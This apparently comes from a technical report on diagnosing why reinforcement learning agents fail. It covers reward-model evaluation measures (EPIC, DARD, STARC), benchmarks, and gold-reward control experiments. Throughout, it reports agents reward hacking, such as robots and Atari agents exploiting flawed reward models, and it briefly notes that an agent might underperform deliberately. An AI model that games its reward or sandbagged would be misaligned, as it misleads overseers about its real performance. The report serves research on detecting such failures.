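When an agent fails, comparing its score under the reward model with its true success separates reward hacking from other failures. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for robots. The paper's 8-billion-parameter model, also called SOLE-R1, takes video of a robot, reasons in words about what has changed, and estimates the robot's progress towards a written goal. This estimate was the only reward for robots that began with random movements. They reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the reward.

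With GPT-5 and Gemini models as the reward, most failures combined high scores with low true success. The robots were reward hacking: they had found movements that the reward model wrongly scored as success. With SOLE-R1, failures more often combined low scores with low success. Schroeder and colleagues call these failures "signal-limited" and attribute them to rewards too flat or noisy to guide learning. Their term is broader than signal failure as defined here, because at least three different faults produce low scores with low success.

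| Possible cause of low scores and low success | Type of failure |
|---|---|
| The video shows progress, but the reward model misses it | Reward-model failure |
| The video doesn't show the progress, for instance because the gripper hides a latch | Signal failure |
| The robot makes no progress, and the low scores are correct | Optimisation failure |

Even a perfect reward would give low scores to a robot that never got near the goal. An agent might also underperform deliberately, which would produce the same low scores.

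Schroeder and colleagues provide some evidence for the first two causes. They manually reviewed 100 attempts across all the reward models. For SOLE-R1, 34% of the errors came from missing brief events, such as first contact with an object, and 29% involved objects whose state was unclear from the available views. They also trained a version that gave its estimate without reasoning first. Its rewards were flatter and noisier, and failures shifted towards low scores with low success. A weaker reward model can therefore produce this pattern, but this doesn't show that a weak reward model caused the full system's remaining failures.

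They also found that in many of these failures, the predicted rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when a robot only hovers near a handle, its true progress hardly changes, and even small prediction errors will produce a low correlation. The experiments that started from random movements did not include robots trained on the true reward, a comparison that could have shown whether the robots could learn the failed tasks at all.

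Whether an agent appears able to learn a task can depend on the reward used to test it. In a separate experiment, Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1's continuous estimates to steer an extensively trained robot policy on a long task in a cluttered scene. Success rose from 2% to a median of 12%. Steering with a sparse reward failed entirely, so a control that rewarded only final success could have made the task look impossible for the agent.

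### The same reward with a different starting policy

Whether a reward is good enough can also depend on what the agent knew before training. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. They weakened the supervision by using as few as 8 problems, by replacing some of the correct answers in the key with wrong ones, or by dropping the answer key and rewarding the model for confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. For each model, they kept only problems it had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, so at the start it gave both correct and incorrect answers to every problem.

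The table shows results for training on 8 mathematics problems. Training reward counts as levelling off when it first reaches 99% of its maximum.

| Starting policy | Steps until training reward levelled off | Gain by then on the MATH-500 test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | 55 | 10.8 points |

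Llama reached its maximum reward soonest and improved least on new problems. Once a model answers all 8 problems correctly in every attempt, all the answers in each group get the same score and the gradient vanishes again, this time because every score is at the maximum. Performance on new problems then depends on what the model has already learned. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long climb in reward before this point predicts success on new problems, although the two Qwen models show that the relation is loose.

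The models also responded differently to wrong answer keys. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama's results got worse once half were wrong. On mathematics, its training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong answers, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Without an answer key, rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training.

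Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety did not explain its failure to learn. The two models differed in how often their reasoning supported their answers. Another language model judged each chain of reasoning, and in mathematics it found that the reasoning supported Llama's correct answers much less often than Qwen's. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama was memorising answers.

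They then changed the starting policy and kept the weak rewards. Some versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model were first trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Each version was then trained to imitate either the full reasoning or only the final solution for 43,500 problems. After training on full reasoning, the model could learn from 8 problems and from majority voting, and the extra mathematical text made the gains larger. When 70% of the answers were wrong, the strongest result required both, and full reasoning without the extra text produced no meaningful improvement. The standard Llama Instruct model did not improve in any of the three settings.

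The experiment shows that preparation can turn failure into success under an unchanged reward, but it doesn't establish that the quality of the reasoning made the difference. The examples with full reasoning also contained nearly four times as many tokens and taught the model to write longer answers.

Llama did better with clean labels, and it also did better with preparation when the labels stayed bad. Both the labels and the starting policy limited what it learned, so a test that changes only one of them can miss the other. A developer who tried the corrupted answer key only on Llama would probably have blamed the labels, while one who tried it only on Qwen would have called them adequate.

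## Testing a reward model without training an agent

The easiest way to tell a bad reward from bad optimisation requires no training. The developer takes an answer that is better than the agent's, has the reward model score both, and checks which score is higher, as Tien and colleagues did with their robots.

### Scoring a known good answer

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test and introduces it with speech recognition. Someone says "I love machine learning" and the system writes "I love robots". The system has a formula that scores any transcription and a search procedure that looks for the highest-scoring one. If the correct transcription scores higher than the one the system wrote, the search missed it. If it doesn't, even a perfect search can't be counted on to return it, so the fault is in the scoring.

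Reinforcement learning has the same two parts, with the reward as the scoring formula and training as the search. Ng's example is a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off but lands more roughly than a human pilot. The developer compares the reward for the pilot's landing with the reward for the learned one. The pilot's landing only has to be better than the agent's, not the best possible. In the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator before making this comparison. If the learned controller flies well in simulation but badly on the real helicopter, the simulator is at fault. Similarly, if the summariser is accurate on its training reports but not on new ones, that suggests the training reports were too few or too narrow.

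A single pair proves little, so Ng recommends repeating the test on many errors and counting the results. If the scoring is at fault in 95% of them, better optimisation can remove only about 5% of the errors. For the summariser, the accountant could take 100 faulty summaries and correct only the error in each, keeping the rest of the text and the length the same. A complete rewrite would also change the style, which might affect the reward model's score.

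When the corrected summaries score higher than the originals, the developer should suspect the optimisation, but the reward model may still be faulty. Some other summary, worse than both the original and the corrected one, might score higher still, and better optimisation would find it. The difference in score can also be too small for the agent to learn much from, as happens when a reward model has low reward variance.

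The KL penalty can produce the same result. Suppose the corrected summary scores 0.5 points higher than the faulty one and β is 0.1. Perfect optimisation would multiply the odds of writing the corrected summary rather than the faulty one by about 148. If the starting model was 10,000 times as likely to write the faulty summary, the trained agent would still be about 67 times as likely to write it. The developer would need to lower β or prepare the starting model better.

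### Asking the supervisor about the same pair

If the corrected summaries score no higher, the fault is in the reward, but it could have come from either the supervisor's feedback or the reward model. To find out which, the developer asks the original supervisor to compare the same two summaries twice, first with only what she normally sees and then with the appendix also open at the relevant table. The order matters because she cannot forget the table once she has seen it. Nobody should tell her which summary the accountant corrected.

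| Reward model gives the higher score to | Supervisor picks, with usual information | Supervisor picks, with full information | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Corrected | Corrected | Optimisation |
| Corrected | Faulty | Either | Optimisation, though more of her labels could make the reward model worse |
| Faulty | Corrected | Corrected | Reward model |
| Faulty | Faulty | Corrected | Signal: she lacked information |
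| Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Signal: she misses the error or does not mind it |
| Either | Corrected | Faulty | Unclear: repeat the comparison |

The supervisor's mistakes can put any single pair in the wrong row, so the diagnosis should again rest on counts over many pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the corrected summary higher in 51 of 100 pairs, and the supervisor picks it in 53 pairs without the appendix and 92 with it. The first two counts each have a standard error of about 5, so neither is clearly different from guessing. The supervisor can recognise the errors when she has the appendix but usually misses them without it, so the easiest fix is to show it to her. If she had picked the corrected summary in 90 pairs both with and without the appendix, the developer would need to work on the reward model instead.

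A result suggesting that the reward signal is flawed is still provisional, because a reward model that took into account what the evaluator had not read might learn more from the same verdicts.

### Comparing two reward functions directly

Testing a reward model on pairs of answers covers only the cases the developer thought to check. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures how far a learned reward is from the true one overall.

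Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues point out that this can make a good reward look bad if training fails to optimise it (a false negative), and can also make a bad reward look good (a false positive). In their example of a false positive, a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A, so nobody notices the mistake until A becomes unavailable and the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

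For the summariser, A could be a summary with the right figure, B one with a note that the figure is missing, and C one with an invented figure. An agent trained on the faulty order would do well on every report that contains the figure but invent one for every report that doesn't.

EPIC has to ignore differences between rewards that don't affect which policy is best. One of these is reward for progress based on potentials, also called shaping. Let s be the stage before a move, a the action and s′ the stage after it. EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

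C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · (average reward for moves out of s′) − (average reward for moves out of s) − γ · (average reward for all moves)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The averages cover randomly chosen actions and next stages.

Suppose a job has three stages, outline, draft and submitted, and only a move to "submitted" earns anything, a reward of 3. A second developer uses the same reward but gives the draft a potential of 5. Moving from outline to draft now earns 5 instead of 0. With no discounting and all stages equally likely, the formula gives:

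| | Reward for outline to draft | Average out of draft | Average out of outline | Average of all moves | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| With shaping | 5 | −2.33 | 2.67 | 1 | −1 |

The potential raises the reward for entering the draft by 5. It also lowers the average reward for transitions from the draft by 3.33 and raises the average for transitions from the outline, which the formula subtracts, by 1.67. Together, these changes cancel the 5.

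EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, and turns it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change the distance. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If A, B and C are truly worth 10, 5 and 0 but the learned reward gives them 10, 0 and 5, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. EPIC therefore detects that the learned reward misranks B and C, even when the agent can choose A, which both rewards rank highest.

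Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm a learned reward can do. Regret is the true reward lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one. It is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is large if either policy often makes moves that are rare in the set used to compute the distance. The bound shrinks to zero with D, but it is loose. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1, γ is 0.99 and K is 1. A distance of 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98, allows a regret of 160, while no policy can score above 100 or below −100.

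In practice, the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues tested several rewards in a simulated maze, then trained new policies on each, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True score, original maze | True score, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
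| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The reward learned from demonstrations gives a real example of a false positive. The method trains a policy alongside the reward, and that policy scored −5.4, close to the best, but a new policy trained on the finished reward scored −27.3. The researchers built the last reward to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance was tiny until the researchers added moves by an expert, which got past the wall more often. EPIC can therefore miss errors in places that the agent will visit but the chosen moves do not reach, just as an ordinary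 test set can.

### Impossible moves and a better guarantee

EPIC's averages include moves between every pair of stages, even moves that can't happen, such as going from "submitted" back to "outline" in the example above. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a problem because a learned reward gives arbitrary scores to impossible moves, which never appear in its training data. A home robot's reward model, for instance, has no training examples of the robot teleporting across a room.

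Wulfe and colleagues compared two learned rewards on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82.3, about the same as one trained on the true reward, while a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored only 32.8. Yet EPIC, computed on random moves, put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the label-based one. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average over moves that are possible or nearly so. It ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one, though such a small gap gives little indication of how much worse one policy would be.

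DARD gives up some of EPIC's generality in return. It assumes the environment will work the same way after training, whereas EPIC is meant to cover environments that change. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because small errors in the learned reward then dominate the comparison.

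Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC's guarantee compares the lost reward with the size of individual rewards, when it should compare it with the gap between the best and worst policies. If that gap is only 1 point, an agent that loses 1 point has the worst possible policy, but the loss looks negligible next to individual rewards in the hundreds. They also prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically, so a positive distance doesn't show that a learned reward would do harm.

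Their own family of measures, also called STARC, limits the loss as a share of what is at stake. If the learned reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, then switching to it costs at most

U · (true reward of the best policy − true reward of the worst policy) · distance

for some constant U. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always means some such switch would be costly. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

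STARC also ignores differences in what an action's possible results are worth if the action's average reward is the same. In the earlier example, an action led to result X or Y with equal probability, and the results were worth either 1 each or 9 and −7. STARC treats these two rewards as the same because the action is worth 1 on average under both. EPIC treats them as different, which is useful if the probabilities might change. The better measure depends on whether the agent will stay in the environment the developer tested.

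Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable version of STARC. In a larger robot simulation, where they had to use samples to estimate the distances, STARC put the rewards in the expected order, but the values were far off. The distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it should be 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate for a reward and its opposite was 1.71. A developer could use these estimates to rank several reward models but not to decide whether one is good enough.

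### When nobody knows the true reward

All three measures compare the learned reward with a reference, but developers use reward models mainly when they cannot write down the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute from a large set of human data. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the substitute. They also suggest grouping reward models trained in different ways and trusting the largest group. But reward models that learned from the same supervisor can share her errors, as with ensembles.

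A developer can apply the same idea to language models with a modest number of expert scores. A reward model that scores finished summaries has no intermediate stages to shape, but adding 10 points to every summary of one report is just as harmless, because the agent does not choose which reports it summarizes. The developer should therefore subtract each report's average score before computing the correlation. Otherwise, differences between reports could hide errors in how the reward model ranks summaries of the same report.

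Suppose the reward model, the supervisor and the accountant all score several summaries of each report. After this adjustment, the reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the supervisor's, which gives a distance of 0.22. The supervisor's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the accountant's, which gives a distance of 0.5. A reward model that copied the supervisor perfectly would still be 0.5 away from the accountant, so most of the error is in the signal. The supervisor should score each summary more than once, since her random slips would otherwise count as a difference in standards.

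### Seeing what a reward model responds to

A distance shows how wrong a reward model is but not why. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the score, to look for the reason. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The researchers use the map to form a hypothesis about what the reward model relies on, then test it by altering the input by hand.

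In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid and earned 1 point for reaching a goal block. The reward model received images from before and after each move and learned to predict the points. The agent hides the block when it reaches it, so the model should need the first image to tell whether the agent has reached the goal. But the saliency map showed that the model's prediction depended almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. When they removed the goal, the model predicted close to 1 point, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the prediction for reaching the first fell to about 0.

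In the next environment, a grid with two goals, a policy trained on this flawed reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that such a policy would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would learn to seek that object. Saliency maps and altered inputs can reveal that a reward model has learned a wrong rule, but they don't show whether that rule will make the agent behave badly.

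Altered inputs are easy to make for text, and inserting an error takes less skill than finding one. The summariser's developer could take accurate summaries and change one figure in each, sometimes a figure from the main text and sometimes one from the appendix. If the score falls only when the figure comes from the main text, the reward model has learned to detect wrong figures, and the gap probably exists because the supervisor doesn't read appendices. If the score doesn't fall in either case, the reward model is missing errors that the supervisor catches.

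### What benchmark scores predict

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy on a public benchmark. One such benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. These prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Prompts in a sixth group, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several correct answers. The reward model must score all of them above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any. About 70% of the benchmark's prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1 out of 100, but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

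The benchmark is still in use, and *RM-OPD* (October 2026) includes it among eight test suites. Other benchmarks cover more specialised tasks. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Long-form RewardBench uses answers that require judging a whole document and examines the effects of length and error position, so it would suit the summariser better.

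These scores predict some uses of a reward model much better than others. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from standard tests, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers. But picking from 16 answers is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8, so the reward model rarely has to score unusual text.

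Reinforcement learning gave a different result when Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, because they came from a different starting model than the policy did. Results were also worse when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model.

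Other experiments also found that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts how well it works for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. Even their improved versions of accuracy had a correlation below 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and in some settings the correlation was negative. With only 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.7, so these results show that accuracy is unreliable but don't establish how unreliable it is.

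Shang and colleagues explain part of the problem by showing that equally large errors can have very different effects. An error on an answer the policy almost never writes does little harm. Overrating a bad answer also does little harm if its score stays below the policy's current average, because training still makes the answer less likely. Some errors help. Suppose the best answer should score 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy writes the mediocre answer 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. In a simplified model of training, the push towards each answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage over the average reward. The push towards the mediocre answer is about 89 times as strong as the push towards the best one, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would lead the policy to the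 best answer sooner.

The same effect limits the value of partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, but rewarding only complete success could teach it both. Their improved accuracy measure ignores a wrong ranking when all the worse answers score below the policy's average, and it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did.

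A reward model can also choose the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that explain their verdicts. On pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B chose correctly 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B 88.5%. Each judge then supplied the reward in training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

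Lai and colleagues then compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations. In their example, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly picks the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. When the judges' verdicts on RewardBench 2 were correct, Qwen3-14B's explanations missed the real reason 20.1% of the time and RRM-32B's missed it 36.7% of the time. A policy trained with a judge that rewards bullet points can learn to write bullet points without becoming kinder. The evidence is limited because the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and graded the judges against them. The more successful judge also belonged to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped.

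A more basic limitation is that a benchmark scores the summariser's reward model by the standards of the people who built the benchmark. A low score could mean that the reward model is weak or that its supervisor wanted something else, and a high score doesn't show that the supervisor's labels covered appendix tables.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's criteria, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the performance of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do. But even when a test closely matches the training task, the reward model that scores best can be the wrong choice. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with 8 billion parameters was highly accurate on a fixed set of answers, but it gave nearly the same score to every answer in each group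 the policy wrote during training. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters gave more varied scores and produced the best policy in the comparison. The paper recommends choosing a judge by the quality of the policy it trains, which requires the training runs that these tests were meant to avoid.

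## Training experiments that change one part at a time

Scoring a few answers can suggest where a fault lies, but finding out what the agent would have learned without the fault requires a training run. The developer changes one part of the system, trains again from the same starting policy with the same settings, and compares the results. A gold-reward control uses the true reward in place of the reward model. Other experiments keep a reward model and change its labels, size or inputs, or the agent that learns from it.

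| Replacement | What a change in the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| True reward for the learned reward | If the agent improves, it can learn the task and the learned reward was holding it back | Whether the fault began in the labels or in the reward model |
| Simulated labels for human labels | If the agent improves, the human labels were at fault | Whether people made slips or wanted something different |
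| A larger reward model | If the agent improves, the smaller model was missing something | Whether the larger model learned more from the labels or already knew more |
| Fuller inputs for the reward model | If the agent improves, the old inputs made the reward worse | Whether a better reward model could have managed with the old inputs |
| A new policy, trained on the finished reward model | If it does worse than the first agent, the reward model misjudges behaviour that the first agent avoided | Whether the reward model is too small or its labels too narrow |

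Simulated labels come from a program that knows the true reward and prefers whichever output earned more of it.

An unchanged result is harder to interpret, because removing one of two faults may not change the outcome. For example, if the agent also fails when trained on the true reward, it cannot learn the task with these settings, but the reward model may be faulty too.

*FARL* (2026), which describes an automated pipeline for designing reinforcement learning systems, similarly notes that failure with one learner or one training budget does not rule a component out. The pipeline also requires each diagnosis to predict what a change will improve. A specific prediction is less likely to come true by luck than a prediction that the score will rise. Suppose a robot touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. If the robot is rewarded for approaching the object but not for holding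 it, a new reward should make the robot hold on for longer. If the robot's observations make the target hard to locate, new observations should make its movements more direct.

### Three sources of reward for one task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, separately using the true reward, a reward model fitted to simulated labels, and a reward model fitted to human labels. For each label, the labeller compared two clips of one to two seconds. The performance gap between agents trained with the true reward and those trained with simulated labels measures what is lost by learning the reward from comparisons, and the gap between simulated and human labels measures what is lost by relying on people.

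Either gap can be negative. Robots trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward, which made the task easier to learn. On a task with a walking robot called Ant, human labels worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

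### Nine Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used the same design to find out why some agents scored badly. Their agents played nine games with the score blacked out. Each agent first imitated recordings of a human expert, then trained on a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. The labellers compared 500 pairs at the start and the rest while the agent was training. The labeller was a program that read the game's score in most runs, and contractors compared the clips in the others.

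Ibarz and colleagues list four possible sources of a poor score (this report's terms are in brackets). With simulated labels, the reward model may fail to fit the labels (reward-model failure), or the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward (optimisation failure). With human labels, people may also click the wrong clip (random error in the labels) or want something other than a high score (systematic error in the labels). The list leaves out a reward model that fits its labels well but gives the wrong reward to behaviour it has not seen, although they found this failure in a later experiment in the same paper.

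Ibarz and colleagues tested the reward model's fit by comparing its loss with the lowest loss the labels allowed. They also plotted the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. In most games, the reward models trained on simulated labels followed the score reasonably well, so a poor fit did not explain the low scores.

Ibarz and colleagues also corrupted the simulated labels at various rates and trained again, to separate the effect of labelling mistakes from the effect of differences in what the contractors preferred. The contractors' error rate was between 5% and 10%, and errors at that rate did little harm in most games. In Pong and Breakout, however, human labels produced clearly worse agents than simulated ones. The contractors had favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by letting the ball past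 and making an easy hit on the restart.

### Why three games point to different causes

In three of the games, the diagnosis depends heavily on which runs are available. The true-reward and imitation scores below come from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which introduced the learning algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues used. The demonstrations are the expert recordings.

| Training | Enduro | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
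|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, no demonstrations | 2,200 | 0.1 | 154 |
| True reward and demonstrations | 1,930 | 4,640 | 42,500 |
| Demonstrations only | 135 | 576 | 43,000 |
| Simulated labels, no demonstrations | 1,600 | No progress | No progress |
| Simulated labels and demonstrations, with extra labels made from the demonstrations | 1,200 | 3,000 | 52,000 |

In the 2017 experiments, an algorithm called A3C learned the racing game Enduro poorly even from the true reward, because random driving rarely overtakes another car. With simulated labels it scored 0. Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm, DQN, and reached 1,600 with simulated labels and no demonstrations. The earlier failure therefore came mostly from optimisation. DQN's higher score would be weak evidence for this on its own, because the two projects also used different reward models and numbers of labels, but A3C's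 trouble with the true reward also supports it.

Human labels also enabled A3C to learn Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. The simulated labels were correct but hard for the agent to learn from. A developer who had run only the comparison between human and simulated labels might have concluded that the simulated ones were wrong. Changing the reward can fix an optimisation failure, so an improvement after the change does not show whether the original reward was wrong.

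Enduro's reward model also had the worst fit of the nine, with a loss more than four times the minimum. The game awards points continuously, so the program labeled one clip as better even when the two differed by a single point. The reward model missed these small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes, and its predictions still followed the score closely. Anyone judging the reward model by its fit to the labels would have blamed it for any failure.

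In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent without demonstrations scores almost nothing even when trained on the true reward, which is an optimisation failure. Demonstrations fix this, and the agent then scores 3,000 with simulated labels but still fails with human ones. The contractors penalised deaths, although the game does not, and the agent became passive. The game is also unusually sensitive to wrong clicks at the contractors' error rate. Both kinds of label error contributed, but the experiments do not show how much each did.

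An agent without demonstrations also fails at Private Eye, but imitation alone scores as well as training on the true reward. Adding simulated labels made the imitating agent much worse. Points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the labeling program marks those pairs as ties. Ibarz and colleagues generated extra labels automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's play and marking the expert's clip as better. With these labels, the agent scored 52,000.

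The extra labels may have helped by covering parts of the game that the agent had not reached, or by supplying a preference where the score gave none. Ibarz and colleagues tried comparing pairs of expert clips, which would have widened the coverage as well. They saw no change in performance, but they do not report the result for each game. This slightly favours the second explanation, which would make this a signal failure even though every original label was correct.

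### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

In these experiments the reward model and the agent learned together. Whenever the agent found a way to earn reward without playing well, labellers saw new clips of that behaviour and rated it poorly. A good final score shows that this process worked, but the finished reward model still might not be able to train another agent.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it. This reward model had learned from all of its labels before the new agent started, but the agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed. Since the labels were simulated, the failure came from the reward model,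 which had no labels on the tricks that the new agent discovered.

Christiano and colleagues had seen a related failure when they collected all the labels at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied why a reward model fails when used to train a new agent. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and kept the number of simulated comparisons at 2,000. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and used each one to train five new agents.

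With more training, the first agent's true reward rose, but the new agents' true reward fell. Reward models are usually judged by the performance of the agent trained alongside them, and the worst reward model scored highest on that measure.

The labelled clips may explain the difference. With 8 million steps, the first agent soon ran well and most of the clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million steps the clips showed bad, middling and good movement. A new agent starts out moving badly, and McKinney and colleagues think the reward model from the 8-million-step run was trained on too little bad movement to help the agent improve. They did not test this directly, for instance by adding clips of poor running to that model's training data.

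The effect did not appear in a small grid world, where longer training increased the measured distance between the learned and true rewards but new agents did no worse. In another grid, the design of the reward model mattered more. Some new agents trained on a single reward model earned almost nothing, because that model gave high scores to places the first agent had rarely visited. When trained on the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The first agents performed about the same in both cases, so the difference appeared only in the new agents.

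Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) later had more success in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a human-written reward function and learn a correction to it from comparisons between the current agent's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. They then trained new agents on the repaired rewards in simulations of motorway traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. All three rewards produced near-optimal agents.

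When the researchers trained the new agents for longer than the original ones, the pandemic agent improved and the traffic agent held up, but the insulin agent eventually got worse. They recommend training a new agent for the same number of steps as the reward model's own agent. If retraining succeeds, it therefore shows only that the reward is safe to reuse with up to as much optimisation as was tested.

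The repaired rewards may have held up better because the written part of the reward still applies where there are no labels, or because the reference policy kept ordinary behaviour in the data. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, so the policy's skill does not explain the improvement. The experiments do not distinguish between the remaining explanations.

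### Gold-reward controls on recent systems

A gold-reward control can reveal damage that a rising success rate hides. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores camera images against a written instruction. The control used the same starting policy, learning algorithm and training budget, but took its reward from the simulator's own record of whether the drawer had opened.

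| Reward | Change in success | Change in failures that open the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True reward | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer, with edited images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

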